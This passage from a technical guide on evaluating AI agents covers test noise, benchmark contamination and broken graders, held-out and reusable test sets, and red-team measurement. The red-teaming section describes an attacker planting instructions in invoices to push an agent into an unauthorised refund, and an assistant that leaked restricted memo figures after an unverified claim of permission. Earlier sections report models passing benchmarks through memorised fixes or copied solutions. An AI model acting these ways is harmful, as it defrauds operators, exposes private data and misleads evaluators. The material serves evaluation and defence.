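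Some changes happen outside the evaluator's control. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors because of too many requests, cut answers short or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. The model that plays the customer can also affect the score, so the shop should use the same exact version of it in every run.

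Other settings matter less. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, across different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the outputs are). Its scores varied about as much across repeated runs with identical settings.

Sometimes the runner has to change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page logs numbered runner versions. A major upgrade in February 2026 changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-ran key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version. The shop can do the same on a smaller scale. It should never change the runner and the agent in the same comparison, so it can run the current agent in both the old and the new runner, then use the new runner's result as the new baseline.

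### When a failure should block a release

Suppose the shop's suite has 200 items and the agent passes each of them 99.5% of the time. The engineers change nothing, and the release rule says that every item must pass. If the items fail independently, the chance that all 200 pass is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37,$$

so the rule blocks an unchanged agent in 63% of runs. Engineers who see this every other day will soon learn to rerun the whole suite until it passes, and then the rule is useless.

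A simple remedy is to run each failed item again and block only if it fails twice in a row. The chance that this happens to at least one item is

$$1-(1-0.005^2)^{200} \approx 0.005,$$

so the rule now blocks an unchanged agent in about 0.5% of runs.

With the retry, the rule still catches every item that a change has broken completely, but it misses more partial failures. If the pass rate on the identity check falls from 99.5% to 80%, the strict rule catches the fall in 20% of runs and the retry rule in only 4%. It is better to rerun a failed item ten times and block if at least two of the reruns fail. That catches the fall in about 12% of runs and blocks an unchanged agent in about 0.1%. It also adds only about ten reruns to a normal run, because only about one of the 200 items fails.

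Even 12% is too low for an agent that pays out money. For the few items where an occasional failure does real harm, the shop should make twenty attempts before every release, whether or not the first one fails, and allow at most one failure. This would catch the fall to 80% in 93% of cases and raise a false alarm on an unchanged item in fewer than 0.5%. Items about tone can be tested less strictly, and a failure on one can produce a warning instead of blocking the release.

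All these figures depend on failures being independent. When a hosting company is overloaded or a machine runs out of memory, many items fail together, and an immediate retry fails too. Graders can also crash. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, one testing program could launch as many as 128 parallel processes on a small file and crash without running any tests. The runner should report such errors separately from wrong answers and repeat the affected items later.

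### Comparing two versions

A team also wants to know whether the agent has got worse overall. Suppose the old version passed 190 of the 200 items and the new one passes 186. Nine items that used to pass now fail, and five that used to fail now pass. The score has fallen by 2 percentage points. With $b$ new failures, $c$ new passes and $n$ items, the standard error of the change, meaning its typical random error, is

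$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{9+5-4^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.019,$$

or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 1.7, so the fall is not established. Put more simply, 14 items changed their result. If the new version were no better or worse, each of them would be as likely to change one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time.

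This calculation is called a paired comparison because it compares each item with itself. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 2.4 points, because it would count differences in item difficulty as noise. Those differences are large. In the scaffold runs by Dan and colleagues, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the remainder was variation from run to run, so even a paired comparison benefits from repeated attempts.

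The same study shows that many task results can change without indicating a real difference in performance. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks under one scaffold that it failed under another, and 21 tasks showed the reverse. The results of 36 tasks therefore differed, but the two scores were only 0.9 points apart, well within the noise. Sometimes the difference is clearly real. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking access to leaked solutions turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

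At the shop's rates, establishing a 2-point fall would take a suite of about 670 items. The engineers can instead rerun the nine items that newly fail and read the transcripts. If the identity check is among them and fails in eight out of ten reruns, the agent has regressed, regardless of the total score.

### Readable suites as a measure of progress

Scores on public suites are easy to quote, so developers have often used them to show how much better a new model is. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) is an early measurement of what goes wrong with this use. It compared GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, with GSM1k, about a thousand new problems that people wrote to match the old ones in style and difficulty.

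Xwin-Math-7B scored 52.9% on the old problems and 42.8% on the new GSM1k problems, while Llama-2-70b scored 53.8% and 51.6%. Mistral-small dropped from 66.8% to 60.5%. Nearly all models in this range did worse on GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly harder. But that would hardly explain why Xwin-Math-7B lost ten points and Llama-2-70b only two, when their scores on the old problems were almost the same. The paper concludes that some model families, including Mistral and Phi, had overfitted, while others showed little or no sign of it. The models are long out of date, but the design was good, and comparisons with private tests still use it.

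The answers in GSM8k are numbers, which a program can check easily. Software repairs are much harder to grade, and SWE-bench Verified had broken graders as well as contamination. OpenAI published this suite of 500 repairs to public Python projects in August 2024. Engineers selected the repairs from 1,699 candidates, with three reviewing each candidate. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem, and tests from the original project then check that its repair works and breaks nothing else. The agent doesn't see those tests during the run, but anyone can download them.

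The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, as in one problem where the tests covered three bugs and the description covered only one.

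OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited, which were the ones hardest for its model. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the suite, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If no honest repair could pass the flawed tests, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above what models had already reached.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix from a snippet of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix from the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed parts of them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but not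 how much this raised their scores.

Contamination can also help a model pass a broken grader. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, so even a better programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

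### SWE-Bench Pro and its withdrawn recommendation

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng and colleagues had designed SWE-Bench Pro to limit contamination and divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Who may read the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI, which built the suite |
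| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scale AI, which publishes only the scores |

The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. Scale Labs describes these licences as a legal deterrent to training on the code. They may deter some developers, but they don't prevent access to the code.

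GPT-5 scored 25.9% on the public set, with the $2 limit, and 15.7% on the commercial set. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. These gaps are weak evidence of contamination because the startups' code may be harder to work with. The held-out set is more like the public one and would have allowed a better comparison, but Deng and colleagues saved it for later and published no scores on it.

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that set. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken and retracted its recommendation,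 about five months after making it.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete repairs, and a model could also pass an unfair test by guessing well or by knowing the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

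OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro because of problems with the graders. In February it had found far less contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Contamination and faulty graders need different tests and different repairs. Contamination inflates scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a suite with both faults can produce a plausible total. Evaluators can check for contamination by asking a model to recite the solution or by writing new items, as with GSM1k. They can check for a faulty grader by giving the task description to an engineer who has never seen the reference solution and seeing whether the tests accept a correct fix.

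Dan and colleagues did this for their revision of the public set. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together, these were 66% of the suite, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but 228 of the repairs dealt only with the grading setup or the environment. They did not change tests to fit descriptions, because that would have changed what the tasks measured.

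An unfair test can hide what systems are able to do. One task was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions did not mention dropping ".app" from "Sample.app". None of the systems that Dan and colleagues had tried passed. After they added the missing detail, all five systems they tested solved the task.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one leading system solves each of them. The suite is saturated, but Dan and colleagues suggest using it as a regression test for coding agents and investigating any failure on a task that all recent systems solve. It suits that purpose well, but a model that has memorised a fix may still pass after a change has damaged its ability to program.

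## Held-out suites: measuring progress on unseen items

Evaluators use a held-out suite to measure how well a system handles tasks it has never seen, where a memorised fix does not help. The suite's items stay hidden from the model and its developers until the run.

Locking the files away is only part of the work. A hidden suite can still mislead if its items closely resemble ones the developers can read, if it has too few items, or if the developers run it too often. The usual procedure has six steps:

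1. Group related items and put each whole group on one side of the split.
2. Choose the number of items from the smallest difference that would change a decision.
3. Write down the comparison before running it.
4. Limit the number of runs.
5. Release no more of the result than the decision needs.
6. Replace items after use.

### Keeping near-copies on one side

*The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a flawed train-test split in a project to build a program that recognises songs in live recordings. Each row of data held a pair of performances, and no row was in both the training set and the test set. But a performance could belong to several pairs, so the program could train on performances A and B and then be tested on A paired with C.

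Splitting by file would also have failed, because one concert may exist as a lossless download, a stream capture and an MP3, and these copies could end up on both sides of the split. Splitting by song still leaves the same night's crowd noise and tuning on both sides, and the program may learn to recognise the night.

The shop could easily make this mistake if its staff turned each of 50 real complaints into ten items by changing the names, products and amounts. A random split of the 500 items would put versions of nearly every complaint on both sides, so the shop should keep all ten versions of a complaint on the same side.

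How large the groups should be depends on what the shop wants to claim. Keeping each complaint together is enough to test whether the agent copes with new complaints. To test whether it copes with new *kinds* of complaint, the shop has to hold out a whole task family, such as every warranty claim. To predict how the agent will do next month, it is best to hold out the most recent complaints.

Sibling items, such as the hidden furniture claim, are deliberate near-copies. The engineers have already worked on the weakness these items test, so the shop should report sibling results separately and leave them out of its estimate for unseen claims.

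Anything computed from hidden items has to stay hidden too. If an engineer tunes the agent's refund threshold on held-out claims, the threshold carries information about those claims. Meiklejohn found that an integrity check had passed because the stored and recomputed values it compared came from the same contaminated calculation.

### How many items

If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

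$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 items and a pass rate of 70%, the margin is 4.0 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so the shop would need about 2,000 for a margin of 2 points and 8,000 for 1 point. Running each item more times reduces the randomness of single attempts but doesn't make up for having sampled too few situations.

Related items provide less information than independent ones. If the 500 items are ten versions each of 50 complaints, and results for versions of the same complaint have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 91 independent items, and the margin is 9.4 points. Variants are easy to write, which makes it tempting to inflate a suite this way.

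When the shop compares two versions on the same items, the paired comparison used for regression suites usually gives a narrower interval than the margin for a single score.

### Writing the comparison down first

The plan should name the candidate, the version of the suite and the runner, the number of attempts per item, the measure, the pass threshold, and the rules for excluding items. Meiklejohn freezes the plan and a digital fingerprint of the candidate before each sealed run, and keeps the labels hidden until scoring.

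People can use information from a test without copying any of its items. Meiklejohn's examples include excluding unusually short tracks after those tracks lowered the score, and stopping work once the score looked acceptable. Either decision might be sensible, but a score that influenced a decision can't also be independent evidence for it.

### A selection set and a final set

Suppose the shop's engineers have 50 versions of the agent's instructions, all equally good, with a true pass rate of 70%. They run every version on the same 500 hidden items. Each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, and the highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore score about 74.6%, which is 4.6 points too high.

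Fifty versions of one agent are likely to fail many of the same items, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. If every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.6$, it would be 2.9 points.

The remedy is to use two hidden sets. The engineers use a selection set to choose among candidates and expect its scores to be somewhat too high. They then run only the chosen candidate on a final set, which plays no part in the choice. Machine-learning textbooks usually call these the validation set and the test set.

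The final set keeps this role only until someone acts on its result. If the agent fails and the engineers go back to work, the failure has influenced the next version, even if they learned only that it failed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after its round. A team with four releases a year and 500 items per final set would need 2,000 new items a year, which may be its largest testing expense.

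According to Meiklejohn, opening a held-out set spoils it only for the claim and the line of versions that the result influenced. The shop can still use its opened set of refund claims to test an unrelated product, check for regressions or help engineers debug. When it is unclear whether a result influenced a version, Meiklejohn treats the set as opened.

Retired items can also show how much a suite has worn out. Suppose the agent scores 78% on 500 retired items and 71% on 500 fresh ones. The 7-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 5.4 points, but the fresh items may be harder. Running another company's agent, which the shop never tuned, on both sets would help show whether wear or difficulty explains the gap. The GSM1k comparison used the same idea.

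### RSEA, an agent that rewrites its own instructions

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) presents an automated version of this process called RSEA. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and changes the written advice in the model's prompt, which consists of a general strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures.

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks with its current advice.
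2. The model reads a sample of the successes and failures and rewrites the advice.
3. The system scores the new advice on a separate validation set.
4. If the new advice does no worse than the current advice, it becomes the starting point for the next round. It becomes the saved best version only if it beats the highest validation score so far.
5. After the last round, the agent runs on a test set with the saved best version.

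The saved version starts out empty, so if no rewrite beats it, RSEA returns the plain agent. The validation set is a selection set and the test set is a final set, although the paper's title uses "held-out" for the selection step.

Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with the plain agent and other ways of improving a prompt. One of these, Dynamic Cheatsheet, updates its advice continuously without checking it on held-out tasks.

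| Benchmark | Test tasks | Plain agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 134, run five times | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% | Not run |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping, scored 0 to 1) | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 |

RSEA's only statistically significant difference from the plain agent is its gain on ALFWorld. On WebShop, every rewrite did worse on the validation set, so RSEA kept the empty advice and ran as the plain agent. The difference between 0.437 and 0.429 is therefore noise between two runs of essentially the same system.

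The τ-bench result best shows why a final test set is needed. RSEA's best validation score rose from 20% to 36% over the rounds, but on the test set it scored 40.0%, slightly below the plain agent. Anyone who saw only the validation scores would have reported a gain of 16 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the validation step and let RSEA choose its advice by its score on the practice tasks. That score reached 100%, but the test score on ALFWorld was 66.7%, which they call severe overfitting. With the validation step, the test score was only 0.6 points higher, at 67.3%. The plain agent scored 63.6%. On this evidence, held-out selection did much more to prevent an inflated score than to improve the agent.

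The RSEA paper argues that the validation step also prevents collapses such as Dynamic Cheatsheet's on WebShop. That is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the step's effect. The paper also acknowledges that RSEA is guaranteed to do no worse than the plain agent only on the validation set, and that a small validation set may not represent the test set.

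### How a score leaks answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that extracts answers from a hidden test using only its scores. Suppose the shop has a test of 500 claims, each with the answer "pay" or "refuse". An engineer who has never seen a claim fills in 50 answer sheets at random and submits them. About half score above 50% by luck. The engineer keeps those sheets and makes a new one from their majority answer for each claim. The new sheet will score about 57% on this test and 50% on any other. With 500 random sheets, it would score about 71% on this test.

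Few developers would do this on purpose, but engineers do something similar when they combine every change that raised the score, because some of those changes helped only by chance on these items.

Statisticians can bound the damage. If developers fix $k$ candidates before anyone sees a score, then with probability $1-d$ every score on $n$ items lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/d)}{2n}}$$

of the candidate's true pass rate. For 500 items and $d = 0.05$, this is 6.1 points for one candidate and 8.7 for 50. The figure for one candidate is wider than the earlier margin of 4.0 points because the formula holds for any pass rate and does not rely on the normal approximation. It also covers the best of the 50, however the developers pick it.

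When developers use earlier scores to choose each candidate, the formula must be changed to count every candidate they *might* have submitted. A total score on 500 items has 501 possible values, so the first score could lead to 501 different second candidates, and the first two scores to 501² third candidates. A "pass" or "fail" result has only two possible values. Counting the possibilities this way gives the following limits on the error for 500 items, at 95% confidence.

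| What developers learn after each run | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all candidates are fixed | 6.1 points | 7.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Pass or fail | 6.1 points | 10.3 points | 19.6 points |
| The exact total score | 6.1 points | 24.4 points | 55.5 points |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are far smaller, but they show why it helps to release less. Rounding is a weak substitute. Blum and Hardt's attack still works if the rounding error is no more than $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 4.5 points for 500 items, so publishing whole percentages would not stop it.

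In the worst case, the error from adaptive reuse is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, while for candidates fixed in advance it is of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Testing a hundred times as many candidates makes the first error ten times as large but increases the second far less. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst case is milder when each item has many possible answers. The refund agent's suite may therefore be less prone to this error, because the correct result is a particular state of the database, which is much harder to reach by chance than "pay" or "refuse".

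### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much harm an ordinary-looking procedure can do. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. The measurements could not predict the label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

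A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in the training data and showed the same correlation in the held-out data. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the held-out data both to check each measurement and to score the classifier.

The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the hidden data. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program compares the candidate's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, it returns only the training score, which the analyst already knows. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so that analysts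 can't work out the hidden score by probing the threshold. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

The guarantee allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting. But it is useless for a suite of ordinary size. Guaranteeing 50 answers to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with at most five questions revealing overfitting, requires about 25 million items. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

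The idea is still practical because the theorem allows any prior estimate in place of the training score. The shop's engineers could submit the agent's score on a suite they can read, and the runner would either confirm that the hidden score is within, say, 4 points of it or report a discrepancy and count it against the budget. Most weeks the engineers would learn almost nothing about the hidden items.

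### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler mechanism for competition leaderboards, called the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if that score exceeds the best so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor can't tell a slight improvement from a slight decline.

One version calculates the margin from the data, as one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. Suppose the shop's new agent and its best earlier one get different results on 60 of the 500 items. The standard error is then about 1.5 points, so the new agent has to gain at least eight more items than it loses. This is a lenient test, roughly equivalent to a 15% significance level. It is meant to withhold meaningless fluctuations and doesn't prove that the new agent is better.

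Blum and Hardt ran their attack against 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed large false gains, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the error expected from chance. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings hardly changed, but that contest had little overfitting, so the second test shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

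The rule's formal guarantee is weak for small suites. With 50 submissions and 500 items, it allows an error of about 40 points. Still, the rule is easy to run and explain. It suits a selection set well, but one planned run per release is safer for a final set.

### What happens in practice

If developers routinely overfitted to test sets as badly as is possible, old benchmarks would be worthless by now. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for such overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

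The public and private scores usually agreed closely. In one contest, competitors made 24,263 submissions against a public part of only 3,171 items, a combination for which the worst-case theory guarantees nothing. Yet the gap among the top tenth of submissions was only about one point, and the private scores were higher, whereas overfitting would have made them lower. Across the contests, any overfitting among the best submissions typically came to less than 1% accuracy.

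One of the exceptions among the 34 contests scored by accuracy had public and private parts that were not comparable random samples. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they came from the brain recordings of seven people. A third had a public part of 90 items. Small suites and suites full of related items are common in AI evaluation, so these exceptions may be more relevant to the shop than the other contests.

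ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, also remained useful. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study that built a new test set by the original procedure. Scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. This was true even of the newest models, whose designers had had the most time to adapt to the old test. The old items could therefore still rank models correctly, even though absolute scores did not carry over to new items.

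Mania and colleagues offer similarity between models as an explanation. Among 66 ImageNet models, pairs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6. When models are this similar, one is less likely to come out ahead by luck. Blum and Hardt add that developers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand.

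Size also helps. By the standard bound for models fixed in advance, the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set could be used to score about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, all to within one percentage point.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches that choose a model's settings by their validation scores. About 40% of the runs showed some overtuning, meaning that the search ended up with settings that did worse on test data than ones it had preferred earlier.

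These studies mostly concern conventional classifiers. If a few people are comparing agents on several thousand varied items, they can probably reuse those items for a long time with an error of about a point. A program that rewrites prompts overnight against 300 items is much closer to the conditions in which reuse does harm, so it needs a separate final set.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

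Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks to find out which kinds become saturated. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. For a benchmark with $n$ items, they calculate

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\big(s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)\big)/\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

$R$ is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of its noise. When the gap is small compared with the noise, $S$ is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

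The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index calculates noise. The usual formula would divide by $n$, but the index divides by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. It therefore treats a benchmark with 500 items as if it had about 22. If the best model on that benchmark scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.84, which counts as high. With the usual formula it would be 0.02, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two formulas, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

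They also report that benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Part of this is arithmetic, since a larger $n$ lowers the index even when the scores stay the same, but larger suites can also distinguish between models that perform more similarly. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but that trend alone was not statistically significant.

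Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, and concluded that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation.

Four private benchmarks are far too few to settle this. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, which is the most favourable case for secrecy, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The private benchmarks may also differ from the public ones in subject, difficulty and age.

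Hidden items are meant to keep scores accurate rather than to prevent saturation, and accurate scores still reach the ceiling when models master the task. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean real mastery, but their index can't identify such cases because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models stuck at 40% would look as saturated as five at 98%.

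Scores on hidden items can saturate quickly, as they have on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation divides the tasks into three tiers. Anyone may read the public tasks. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models through their owners' services, so those companies' servers have received the questions. It reserves the fully private tasks for a competition whose entries run without internet access.

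Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but this is out of date for the first version, on which the foundation has since verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private tasks rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model that scored 62.7% reached 99.9% in a second setup with context-management features designed by OpenAI, so the runner affects scores on hidden items too.

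### Who can check a private benchmark

The announcement of a discussion session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argues for benchmarks that are never published. Public tests end up in training data, and companies optimise for them and report only flattering results. According to the announcement, contamination becomes "impossible by design" if evaluators never release the items, run them under controlled conditions and keep replacing them.

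That claim is too strong, because a question sent to a hosted model has left the evaluator's control, and repeated scores leak information even when the text of the questions does not. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selective reporting unless the evaluator publishes every result. Regularly replacing items is probably the most valuable part of the proposal.

The main objection is that outsiders have to take a private score on trust. They can't tell whether an item is ambiguous, whether the answer key is wrong or whether the suite measures what its name suggests. Truong and colleagues add that an organisation that builds a benchmark and also sells access or advice to AI companies might shape the test to suit its customers. As private leaderboards multiply, a model may lead on one and trail on another, and the public can't find out why.

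Their more encouraging example is NIST's long-running test of face-recognition software. NIST keeps the images secret, often even after an evaluation ends, but tests every vendor on the same data and publishes detailed reports. It can do this credibly because it has no competing product.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its model o3. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could read them and their solutions. The exception was to be a holdout of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

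None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. But other developers were competing on a test whose answers one company could read, and the public learned of this only after that company had announced its score. The 50-problem holdout is a sensible fix, because Epoch AI can compare a model's score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the holdout. A much higher score on the first group would be a warning sign if the two groups are equally difficult. But with only 50 problems in the holdout, the margin of error can be as wide as 14 points, so the comparison would miss a moderate advantage.

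Secrecy may also have let mistakes go uncorrected. In June 2026, more than a year and a half after the launch, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this tier in September and that Epoch AI declared it saturated.

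## Red-team suites: measuring resistance to attack

A held-out suite estimates how often a system fails on requests it has not seen, but an attacker searches for the requests that make it fail. Someone who wants money from the shop's refund agent will keep trying dishonest claims until the agent pays one, and will then send that claim again. An agent that handles 99.9% of ordinary claims correctly may therefore still be easy to defraud.

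Red teams measure resistance to attack in two ways. The first is to replay a fixed set of recorded attacks against every version of the system. Because the attacks stay the same, a change in how many succeed reflects a change in the system, and the paired comparison used for regression suites works here too. The second is a live search, in which people or programs invent attacks and adjust them to what the system does. A live search can find weaknesses that nobody knew about, but no two searches try the same attacks. If one finds three breaches in March and another finds one in June, the system may have improved, or the June team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

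Most teams need both, because the fixed set has to get its attacks from somewhere and goes stale once developers have blocked them.

### The policy, the attacker and the budget

A breach is a violation of a policy, so the team has to write the policy first. For the shop, the policy might be that the agent never pays without an identity check and never pays more than $100 on one order. The team also has to specify what the attacker can do. Here the attacker has an ordinary customer account and can send messages and attach documents, but can't read the order database.

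*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines its tests this way. It has 46 scenarios built on 10 open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a banking assistant. Each scenario specifies the application, its starting state, the security policy, the violation the attacker has to cause, the attacker's permitted actions, and a program called an oracle that checks whether the violation happened. In one scenario, which is close to the shop's problem, a merchant's agent reads invoices and notes for a task that doesn't authorise refunds, and an attacker who can write in those documents tries to make it issue one.

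The search budget sets how many attempts the attacker gets, how many messages each attempt may contain, and how much time or money the search may use. These limits can determine the result. In one GreyZone run, Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming service, used an ordinary employee's account to try to get an office assistant to reveal figures from a memo meant only for management. The assistant refused three times, accepted an unverified claim of permission in the fourth round, and posted the figures in the fifth. The run allowed five messages, and would have counted as a successful defence if it had allowed only four.

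In the other run, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent and failed to extract a secret key. Zhou and colleagues report only these two runs, and one success in two tries is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. GreyZone can also connect to three other red-teaming services, but without results for them there is not yet evidence of which service is best.

GreyZone is meant for that comparison, which matters to anyone reading a red-team report because a search that finds nothing may mean either that the agent resisted or that the search was weak. The shop can tell these apart by running the same search on the old version of its agent, which paid $400 on a split claim in March. If the search misses that known weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that the agent is resistant.

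### Confirming and counting breaches

The team should confirm each breach from the application's records, as it does for ordinary refunds. GreyZone's oracles, for example, inspect outgoing emails or payments newly marked as refunded. They compare these with a baseline to exclude records created while setting up the attack. Runs that time out or crash go into a separate category, as they should in a regression suite.

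Judging only the text can produce very different counts. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They counted some cases where the model invented realistic personal data as data exfiltration, meaning the disclosure of private information. Invented data may cause harm, but nothing has leaked, so a GreyZone oracle looking for protected values would find none.

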